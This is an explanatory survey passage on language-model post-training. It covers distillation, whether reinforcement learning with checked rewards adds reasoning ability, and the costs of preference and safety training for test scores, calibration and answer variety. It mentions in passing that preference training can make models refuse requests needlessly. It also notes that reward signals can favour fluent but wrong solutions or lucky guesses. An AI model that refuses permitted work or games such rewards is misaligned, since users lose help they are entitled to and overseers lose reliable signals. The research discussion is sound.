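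It would be harder to give reinforcement learning and filtered imitation equal computation than equal data. Reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think used 20 machines to generate answers and 8 to train on them. Filtered imitation also needs samples, but developers can generate them once and reuse them, or use samples that someone else has already generated.

### Gains imported from stronger models

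Most of the SFT data in these recipes came from other models. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o wrote the solutions to some 220,000 mathematics problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 35,000 Python programs. For Olmo 3 Think, DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen reasoning model QwQ-32B wrote most of the new reasoning. So when SFT raises the model's MATH score from 43.8 to 95.6, part of that gain may come from the abilities of the models that wrote the data.

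DeepSeek trained R1 with large-scale reinforcement learning before anyone used its answers as SFT data. A model that imitates R1 gets some of the benefit of that training, but a stage-by-stage breakdown counts that benefit as a gain from SFT. The 99% share for MATH therefore shows that this model needed little reinforcement learning of its own, not that a model could reach that score without any reinforcement learning in its history. Qwen 3 32B also contributed to the later stages by writing the preferred answers for DPO and scoring chat answers during reinforcement learning.

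Imitation doesn't always transfer ability. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues warned that models trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style more than its ability. Distilling reasoning, which means training a student on a teacher's written-out reasoning, has produced something close to the reverse. Ettinger and colleagues tested two post-trained Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, one of which DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers:

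| Test | Qwen 2.5 32B | Qwen 32B trained on R1's answers |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 13.4 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 49.9 | 79.5 |
| ZebraLogic | 24.1 | 69.4 |
| GPQA | 44.6 | 61.8 |
| MMLU | 84.6 | 88.0 |
| PopQA (recall of facts) | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| IFEval | 81.9 | 78.7 |

The distilled model is far better at mathematics, code and logic, slightly worse at following instructions, and no better at recalling facts. Its win rate in chat is far below that of Olmo 3 Think after SFT. Much of Olmo's reasoning data was similar, but its developers also included chat, instruction and safety examples. OpenThinker3 7B, a smaller model that had only SFT, has the same imbalance. It scores 57.2 on AIME 2025, level with Olmo 3 7B after SFT, but 24.0 on AlpacaEval 2, against Olmo's 43.9.

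So a student model seems to learn what its demonstrations show. A chatbot's short answer shows its style and conclusion, while a long written solution also shows the steps, including checks and changes of plan. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment, 1,000 mathematics examples improved Llama 3 8B's mathematics far more than LIMA's 1,000 general examples did, which supports this view. Facts are a partial exception. Ettinger and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that Qwen 3 8B has more factual knowledge than their 7-billion-parameter model mainly because Qwen's developers distilled it from their largest model.

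A large gain from training on a teacher's answers doesn't prove that the student lacked the ability. The answers may have taught it to use a method that it could already carry out but rarely used. To test this, a developer could train one copy of the student on the teacher's correct solutions and another on the student's own correct solutions to the same problems. If both copies ended up equally good, the teacher's solutions would have added only convenience. They are most likely to add more on problems that the student almost never solves, because it has few correct solutions of its own to learn from.

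## Whether reinforcement learning adds reasoning ability

A reward model trained on human comparisons gives high scores to solutions that look right, so a fluent proof with an error in the middle may score higher than a clumsy correct one. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead checks the result. In the usual set-up, described in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a solution scores 1 if its final answer matches the known one, or if its program passes every test, and 0 otherwise. Persuasive wording doesn't raise the score, but a faulty derivation that happens to end in the right number still scores 1.

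An automatic check can also confirm solutions that no rater could have judged. Many researchers therefore expected RLVR to teach models new ways of reasoning, much as reinforcement learning had let programs discover new strategies in Go. Unlike many of those programs, which started from scratch, a language model starts with what it learned in pretraining and can improve a great deal just by using that more consistently.

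Few experiments compare the two kinds of reward directly. Mohammadi, Kozák and Giachanou (2025), in *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, trained Qwen2.5 chat models on grade-school mathematics with either DPO on preference pairs or rewards for correct answers and format. At 7 billion parameters, DPO reached 43.5% and the checked reward 72.0%. At 14 billion, the scores were 74.0% and 75.5%, a difference of three questions on a test of 200. Both methods did worse at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion, probably because the researchers used the same training settings for every size. The large gap at 7 billion may have the same cause, so the study is weak evidence that checked rewards work better.

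### One training update

Most RLVR recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or something close to it. In the runs by Yue and colleagues, one update went as follows:

1. Take 128 problems and sample eight solutions to each from the current model.
2. Mark each solution 1 or 0.
3. For each problem, compute the mean and standard deviation of the eight marks, and give each solution an advantage:

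advantage = (mark − group mean) / group standard deviation

4. Change the parameters so that the tokens of solutions with a positive advantage become more likely and those of solutions with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits how far one update can push any token's probability.
5. Discard the solutions and sample new ones from the changed model.

If one solution in eight is right, its advantage is about +2.65 and each wrong solution gets −0.38. If six of the eight are right, each correct one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training therefore has a strong effect on solutions with the rarer outcome, raising the probability of a rare success or lowering that of a rare failure.

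If all eight solutions to a problem fail, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this a zero-advantage group in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, more than 99% of the groups for that problem have zero advantage, so the hardest problems, where a new method would help most, have little effect on training.

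### Reliability and coverage

If a model solves a problem with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Chance of success in one attempt, % | pass@32, % | pass@256, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 22.6 |
| 2 | 47.6 | 99.4 |
| 40 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Training that raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 2% to 40% makes a big difference to a user who asks once. It adds almost nothing to coverage, the share of problems the model can solve within a given number of attempts, when that number is 256, because 256 attempts nearly always included a success before training. If the chance per attempt was only 0.1%, the model had a 22.6% chance of finding a solution in 256 attempts, and it loses that chance if training drives the success rate to zero. This can happen even though the problem produces no training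 signal, because updates for other problems also affect it.

Suppose a test contains equal numbers of these two kinds of problem, and training raises the success rate per attempt to 40% on the easier half and lowers it to zero on the harder half. Pass@1 rises from about 1% to 20%, while pass@256 falls from 61% to 50%. The trained model scores higher for up to about 110 attempts per problem, and the original model scores higher beyond that.

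### Base models with hundreds of attempts

Yue and colleagues found crossing curves like these in real models. For mathematics, they tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of problems, from grade-school exercises to AIME 2024, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The RLVR versions were trained directly from the base models, without SFT. On every set, they solved more problems than the base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts. Coding models and a model for problems with diagrams showed the same pattern, although their starting models were already post-trained.

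The researchers also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems. They tested it on those problems, on 821 held-out problems from the same collection, and on MATH500. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@256:

| Training steps | Training problems, % | Held-out problems, % | MATH500, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
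| 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

In the first 150 steps, the model became two and a half times as accurate on held-out problems and lost less than a point of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on the held-out ones, where coverage fell by more than 4 points. So the later training partly fitted the model to the training problems.

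The evidence that RLVR failed to widen coverage is stronger than the evidence that RLVR narrowed it. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms. On the held-out problems, pass@256 ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above the base model. The differences on both sets of problems are too small to mean much in either direction.

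On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

Yue and colleagues tried several ways to preserve coverage. Sampling 32 solutions per problem during training instead of eight helped slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. Raising the randomness of the trained model's sampling to the base model's level recovered only part of the loss. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse.

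They also argue that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They took 16 solutions from each model to each of two AIME problems and measured the solutions' perplexity under the base model, which is

perplexity = exp( −average of log p(token) )

A low perplexity means that the base model assigns, on average, a high probability to each token in the text. The trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they looked like typical base-model output.

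This evidence is weaker than the coverage results, partly because it comes from two problems and partly because perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which are routine. A new idea could easily go unnoticed in that average. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one step that the base model would take once in a million attempts, that step raises the perplexity by only about 1.4% compared with a step the model was certain to take.

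Pass@k can detect new ability when training adds it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, whereas an RLVR version of the same base model did not. They suggest that reinforcement learning has trouble moving beyond the kinds of text the base model tends to produce because there are so many possible texts. Most samples that differ from those kinds of text are nonsense, so they receive no reward and training makes them even less likely.

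### Lucky guesses

A base model given a thousand attempts may reach the right answer without solving the problem. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is right 0.1% of the time, and 1,024 blind guesses include the right answer about 64% of the time. If many of the base model's rare successes are guesses, losing them in training does not reduce its reasoning ability.

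Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the hardest problems, which a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved, and the RLVR model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, they first removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing any reasoning. Of the remaining hard problems, the base model had a sound solution to five of six (they left out one unclear case), and the RLVR model to four of six.

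The base model's rare successes are mostly real on grade-school problems, but the AIME sample is too small to show much about competition problems. The programming results are better evidence because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the starting models also caught up on those tasks. However, Cai and colleagues cite two studies that reached a more favourable view of RLVR by assessing the reasoning as well as the final answer.

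Guessing also complicates the comparison at the right-hand end of the curves. When the number of samples equals k, each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. A problem with p at 0.1% has about a one-in-four chance of being solved in 256 attempts, whichever model is tested, so a few problems can switch between solved and unsolved from one run to the next without any change in the models.

### Longer training and combined skills

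The 450 steps in the table are few by current standards, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change their result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) claims that much longer reinforcement learning can uncover strategies that the base model does not reach even with extensive sampling. This contradicts the view that the base model sets the limit.

Longer training alone is unlikely to be enough. In their own run, each further 150 steps lowered coverage, so more steps on the same 2,000 problems would probably have lowered it further. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains from prolonged training shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stagnated or even began to fall. NVIDIA then increased the number of solutions sampled in training.

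New ability might also come from combining old skills once each becomes more reliable. If a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem in about 0.03% of attempts, and its pass@256 is only 8%. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time, although it may never have succeeded on such a problem during training.

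The arithmetic in this argument is sound, and it means that whether a gain counts as reliability or new ability depends on whether one looks at steps or at whole problems. By this argument, pass@256 should rise on problems with many steps. In the run by Yue and colleagues it did not rise, even on held-out problems where single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled. Either the unsolved problems needed something other than more reliable steps, or the training was too short and narrow for the effect to appear.

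The starting model's strength may also matter. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, trained three small base models on GSM8K. All three tended to answer the question and then continue with further questions, but the scoring program counted only the last answer. Qwen2.5 1.5B initially scored 20%, though its first answer was right in another 41% of cases. RLVR raised its score to 79%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from learning to stop after the first answer.

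The other two models had little to gain from stopping. When first answers are counted as well, Llama 3.2 1B rose from 8% to 23%, and Gemma 3 1B from about 3% to 12%. Sullivan and Koller interpret these rises as evidence that the models discovered new behaviour. They ruled out one simple form of elicitation, but greater reliability could also produce a rise from 8% to 23% in single attempts. Pass@k for the untrained models would be a better test of whether the behaviour was new. SFT on worked solutions was more effective than RLVR for the weaker models, raising Llama to 32% and Gemma to 24%.

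### Reinforcement learning before SFT

The most interesting case in 2026 for RL adding new ability comes from changing the order of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics. They saved checkpoints during pretraining and trained each one with RLVR alone, SFT alone, or SFT followed by RLVR. They used grade-school maths problems modelled on GSM8K, with one worked solution per problem for SFT by default.

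After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@8 and pass@32 also rose substantially. From 10 billion tokens on, RLVR alone, which used no worked solutions, beat SFT at pass@1 and roughly matched SFT followed by RLVR.

The effect of RLVR on coverage depended on whether SFT came first. In the standard order, SFT raised pass@32 considerably, and RLVR then raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. When RLVR came straight after pretraining, both numbers rose. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the SFT stage caused the narrowing in earlier studies. Their explanation is that a model that has already learned from correct solutions to the same problems mainly refines what it learned, whereas a model without that experience has to explore.

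This can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had also skipped SFT, and their coverage still didn't grow. But the starting models differ. A Qwen base model had question-and-answer data in its pretraining, so it may already have had much of what SFT provides, while a 1-billion-parameter model early in pretraining has more left to learn.

The number of attempts also differs. Bansal and colleagues went up to k = 32. In the invented test with two kinds of problem, pass@32 doubles from 25% to 50% even though training only makes the model more reliable on the easier half and leaves it unable to solve the harder half. A rise at pass@32 therefore shows that the model can solve more problems in a practical number of attempts, but the base model might have caught up at 256. The same applies to Olmo 3's gains from DPO at up to 32 attempts.

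Bansal and colleagues found that RLVR alone was less effective on competition-level problems. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not the gain from RLVR. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining increased that gain considerably. With about 23 worked solutions per problem, SFT alone overtook RLVR at pass@8 and pass@32. Some runs from the earliest checkpoints did not improve at all, and the reported results for those checkpoints exclude those runs.

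Averaging an RLVR update and an SFT update at every step gave the best pass@32 at every checkpoint among the recipes with one worked solution per problem, but pass@1 was lower than with either method alone. This suggests that the model learns partly different things from worked solutions and from its own attempts.

### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for both sides. They ran plain RLVR on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Most of the models had already had some post-training. Pass@256, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500, fell by 0.5 points. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' result and extends it to newer models.

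They then changed the training to deal with zero-advantage groups. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A teacher model then wrote structured solutions to ten problems that took slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were just beyond 256. After a short SFT stage on these 20 solutions, they ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

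This version raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models and also improved pass@1. The SFT stage helps the model occasionally solve problems it would otherwise always fail, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever works. Twenty solutions per round is very little training data, so the ability to apply them to new problems must have come mostly from the model itself and the reinforcement learning.

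The 9.8-point gain is the combined effect of two changes to plain RLVR, the teacher's solutions and the choice of problems, so it still can't all be credited to reinforcement learning. The teacher's solutions also demonstrated checking and trying several approaches, which a model might already have been able to do but seldom did. The result fits the view that RLVR extends what a model can do once success is possible, but that something else often has to make success possible first.

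### Success on every attempt

Preference training on checked solutions falls between these methods. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate problems into formal logic and run them through Z3, a program that checks whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. From a teacher model's many attempts, the researchers kept those with a correct answer and a meaningful use of Z3 for SFT. They then ran DPO on pairs that contrasted these with failed or poorly supported attempts. No stage used RLVR, but the preferences came from checks rather than raters' tastes.

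They tested Qwen3.5-4B on 7,254 problems from 37 collections, with four attempts at each:

| Version | Average single attempt, % | At least one of four right, % | All four right, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| After SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| After SFT and DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |

The largest change is in the last column. The starting model could solve nearly every problem but often failed on some of its attempts. Of the 2,379 problems that the starting model solved one to three times out of four, the DPO model solved 87% every time.

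DPO itself mainly improved reliability and added little coverage. The SFT and DPO versions solved the same 7,213 problems, DPO alone solved another 25, and SFT alone another 8. SFT had missed only 33 problems, however, which left almost no room for a larger gain. On five harder sets of problems, which make a fairer test, DPO raised the share solved at least once from 71.5% to 71.8%, and the share solved on all four attempts from 40.9% to 43.9%.

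More SFT with the same amount of computation did just as well on that last measure, at 44.0%, although the model failed every attempt on more of the problems. The model could therefore become more consistent without learning from the contrast between good and bad attempts.

Four attempts per problem are also too few to show which problems the starting model can't solve. The starting model failed all four attempts on 215 problems, and the DPO model solved about 96% of these at least once. But a model that solves a problem 20% of the time still fails four attempts in a row 41% of the time. In a separate test on 180 problems, increasing the attempts from four to 16 raised the share of problems the starting model solved at least once from 84.8% to 91.1%, but lowered the share it solved on every attempt from 39.5% to 13.9%. Extra attempts help only users who can tell which one is right. For other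 users, the improvement that matters is the reliability that training adds.

### Solutions to open problems

Language models have solved long-standing open problems in mathematics. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2026 paper by Alon and colleagues on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A correct solution to such a problem shows that the finished system has the reasoning ability to solve it, because the solution can't be a lucky guess, as an AIME answer can, and the model can't have memorised it from pretraining if nobody had found it before.

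We can't tell from a finished system's success on a mathematics problem which part of its training produced the ability. The system has gone through pretraining, mid-training on mathematics, SFT and reinforcement learning, and it may also use tools and a very large number of attempts. To credit reinforcement learning, a developer would have to give the base model the same problem, tools and number of attempts. The base model would also need enough light tuning to use the tools and keep to the task, or it might fail for reasons unrelated to mathematics.

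Even then, a failure by the base model would be hard to interpret. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a proof on each attempt will miss it in 1,000 attempts about 37% of the time. A success would be more informative, because it would show that the later training made the proof easier to find but was not necessary for finding it.

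## What preference training costs

Preference training improves what raters compare, but it can make a model worse at things they never look at. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to keep it low for InstructGPT because companies have an incentive to use the unaligned version of a model if the aligned one does some jobs worse.

Preference training can make a model refuse requests needlessly, score lower on standard tests, and give less varied answers. It can also make the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. Each of these problems matters less if the model still has the underlying ability and it has only become harder to elicit.

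### Lower scores on standard tests

After reinforcement learning on customers' prompts alone, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests. It scored lower on SQuAD and DROP, where a model answers questions about a passage, on HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, and on translation from French to English.

The training objective does little to prevent such losses, because both the reward and the KL penalty depend only on answers to customers' prompts. Every update can affect the model's ability to translate, but if few customers ask for translations, a decline in that ability barely changes either term.

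The pretraining term in Ouyang and colleagues' objective is meant to counter this by combining, in each update, a step towards higher reward with a step of ordinary next-token training. It reduced the drop in performance on every dataset and barely changed labelers' ratings. InstructGPT overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, perhaps because predicting how a text continues is close to the pretraining task. It still did worse than GPT-3 on DROP, on translation and on a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions.

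A stronger KL penalty worked less well. It lowered the reward considerably, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 as the reference model instead of the SFT model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty limits the changes developers want on customers' prompts and protects performance on other tasks only indirectly.

Preference training does not always lower test scores. In 2022, Anthropic found that larger models scored higher on standard tests after preference training to make them helpful and harmless. GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed, and DPO raised the mathematics scores of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 but lowered some of their other scores. Some of the losses may also come from SFT, an earlier stage, since Bansal and colleagues found that it lowered general scores more than reinforcement learning did.

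Preference methods also differ in how much they change a model's chat answers. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 methods on Llama 3 8B. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 6.8% after SFT. After preference training, it ranged from 6.4% with ORPO to 22.7% with the paper's own method. Methods with such different effects are unlikely to have the same side effects, so a loss of ability measured for one may not apply to another.

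*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a broader study of how RLHF worsens a model's performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The best remedy was model merging, which combines the parameters of different versions of a model, though a slight loss in performance remained.

Neither remedy shows whether the weakened model still had the ability, because mixing in pretraining text keeps it from declining and merging with an earlier version brings back some of the old parameters. A more direct test would be to train that model briefly on reading questions and see how quickly it recovers. If a few examples were enough, the ability was probably still there.

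### Safety training and reasoning

Models that reason at length seem to lose more from safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained on written-out reasoning. They fine-tuned it for five passes on 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. In one version, the same short piece of reasoning came before every refusal. The other version used SafeChain, a dataset with long reasoning before each answer.

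| Model | AIME 2024, % | GPQA, % | MATH500, % | Harmful answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen chat model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 60.4 |
| Then direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 0.8 |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 30.8 |

Reasoning training had made the model much more willing to give harmful answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on direct refusals almost eliminated these answers, but the model then did worse on all three reasoning tests than the Qwen model had before reasoning training. Because the experiment used SFT, it measures a drawback of safety training, not of preference training in particular.

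Training on direct refusals may have taught the model to reason only briefly about everything. After the same treatment, a second reasoning model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, fell from 55.6% to 40.4% on GPQA, the same score as the Qwen chat model it was built from. If the model can still reason at length but no longer does so by default, starting its response with a few lines of careful reasoning should recover much of the loss.

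Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable in this kind of pipeline, but in their results the amount of reasoning lost for a given gain in safety varies. Training on SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek-trained model's GPQA score by only one point, perhaps because the dataset's examples came from a related DeepSeek model, and reduced harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA and became no safer. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data improved reasoning on some tests.

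One of the questions counted as harmful asks for "the f word" in Spanish. The original reasoning model answered correctly. The SafeChain version tried to answer but got the word wrong, so in this case the training made the model less competent without making it refuse.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several remedies others have tried, including freezing the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better trade-off. That is hard to reconcile with the damage done by direct refusals, unless they did damage because their reasoning was always the same.

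Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trace the tax to conflicts between updates. Let s be the direction in which the safety data would move the parameters, and r the direction in which reasoning problems would move them. If their dot product s·r is negative, the safety update undoes some of what the model needs for reasoning. The method then replaces s with

s′ = s − (s·r / ‖r‖²) · r

Suppose a model has only two parameters, with r = (1, 0) and s = (−1, 2). The dot product is −1, so s′ = (0, 2). The correction removes the part of the safety update that opposed reasoning and keeps the rest. If s·r is zero or positive, s stays as it is.

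The method also trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety data, much as InstructGPT's developers mixed in pretraining text. Sun and colleagues report better safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But the mathematical guarantee holds only approximately, for small updates, and applies only to the kinds of reasoning that the training problems cover.

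### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The usual measure of calibration sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 45 right, or 75%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

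Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out a weakness in this measure in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. The model in the example is right 67% of the time overall. If it reported 67% confidence in every answer, its calibration error would be zero, but nobody could use its confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

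OpenAI reported in 2023 that post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse. Few developers have published such a comparison since. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any.

Pretraining encourages calibration because the best prediction of the next token matches how often each token follows. Reinforcement learning doesn't reward matching these frequencies. Suppose that on some type of question, a model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and each is right that often. If right answers earn a reward of 1 and the model can't tell easy cases from hard ones, the first answer earns 0.4 more on average. With a KL penalty weight of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the first answer a probability of about 99%. The accuracy of sampled answers rises from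 58% to almost 70%, but the model now assigns 99% to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

The chat format may add to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. They also note that most benchmarks reward guessing, since "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

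Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, compared base and post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 2 families on trivia questions. In every family, the post-trained model was less well calibrated. For Olmo 2 7B, they measured the calibration error after each stage, using both the average probability of the answer's tokens and the confidence that the model stated in words:

| After | Error of token probabilities | Error of stated confidence |
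|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 |

About three-quarters of the final calibration error in token probabilities was already there after SFT, so preference training was not the main cause. The confidence the model states when asked became more accurate over the same stages, even though its token probabilities became less well calibrated.

Tan and colleagues use the base model to correct the probabilities without changing the answers. The post-trained model answers a question, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model, given the same question, assigns to the answer's tokens. On the trivia questions, this reduced the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.031 for Llama, from 0.341 to 0.112 for Qwen and from 0.212 to 0.027 for Olmo. On Natural Questions, a harder set, the error was still 0.23 to 0.32.

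Running a second model takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a simple linear map from the post-trained model's final internal state to the base model's, which worked nearly as well. They conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost" in post-training. That seems right, since the map's only input is the post-trained model's own state.

Temperature scaling, a much older repair, adjusts all of a model's probabilities with a single number fitted to questions with known answers. On the trivia questions, it achieved about the same Brier scores as the base model's signals did, which suggests that the post-trained model's probabilities were still informative and mostly needed rescaling. Using the base model, however, requires no known answers. When Tan and colleagues fitted the single number on one dataset and applied it to another, the calibration error rose by an average of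 0.089, whereas the linear map transferred with almost no loss.

Rescaling can't help if a model is no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested this with Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. They sampled 12 answers to each question and treated disagreement among them as uncertainty. They then calculated how often a right answer came with less uncertainty than a wrong one, where 50% is chance:

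| Questions and prompts | Base model, % | Chat model, % |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, one wording | 87.5 | 79.2 |
| Trivia, six wordings | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| Natural Questions, one wording | 77.8 | 68.1 |
| Natural Questions, six wordings | 77.9 | 73.1 |

The chat model was clearly worse than the base model at separating right answers from wrong ones. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of the question, instead of repeating one prompt, closed about half of the gap and hardly affected the base model. The chat model therefore still had some of the information that seemed lost, but repeating one prompt did not reveal it.

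### Less varied answers

If a model gives the same answer 12 times whether or not it knows the subject, agreement among the samples is little evidence that it knows the answer. This is mainly a calibration problem for factual questions, but when a task has many good answers, as with stories or research ideas, the repetition also means the user sees fewer of them.

The formula for the optimum of preference training shows how the repetition arises. If two styles of answer are equally likely at the start and 73% of raters prefer the first, the reward gap between them in the Bradley–Terry model is 1. With β = 1, the trained model uses the first style 73% of the time, matching the raters. With a weaker penalty, the majority preference becomes a near-certainty: the model uses the first style 88% of the time at β = 0.5 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1. Even a 52.5% preference among raters becomes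 88% at β = 0.05. Only answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions.

DPO has the same optimum, and its data can make the concentration worse. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most of their comparisons labelled by only one person each. A single vote looks unanimous, and DPO's loss for such a pair keeps falling however far apart the two probabilities move. The push to separate them weakens as the margin grows, and Qu and colleagues found that it declined during training and then levelled off. Their method lowers β when the margin gets large, which keeps the push strong. This raised Llama 3 8B's win rate from 19.2% with ordinary DPO to 22.7%, but by the reasoning above it may also make the answers less varied.

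Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured the loss of diversity at each stage of training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO against a reward model. They sampled 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's. A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference.

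They also compared summaries across posts, using one summary per post. The RLHF model's output was again less varied on some measures, though only slightly, which suggests a mild tendency to write in one style whatever the input. Picking the best of 16 SFT samples with a reward model did not reduce variety across posts on the first two measures, so selection by a reward model can't be the whole cause.

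In return, RLHF gave better results on unfamiliar inputs. With GPT-4 as the judge, the RLHF model beat the SFT model on Reddit posts and also on news articles, which neither had trained on. However, the RLHF model was already ahead on Reddit posts, and both models lost about the same amount of quality on news articles. In a separate comparison of models trained to follow instructions, RLHF held up clearly better than SFT on the hardest new inputs, which were requests with several steps that build on one another. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how varied those models' outputs were, possibly because their measures of variety work better on short texts.

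When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, both quality and variety fell. The formula predicts that variety would rise, because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model. But real training may stop well short of the optimum. The formula therefore explains why we should expect concentration, but it isn't a reliable guide to fixing it.

Sampling more randomly is another possible remedy, but in the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, it recovered only part of the coverage lost in RLVR. Rewording the prompt may also help. When Cox and colleagues used two paraphrases of each trivia question, differences between the paraphrases accounted for 38% of the variation in the chat model's answers, compared with 34% for the base model. A model unaffected by wording would show about 17%. The chat model's answers therefore depended somewhat more on wording,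 and rewording a question brings out answers that repeated sampling would miss.

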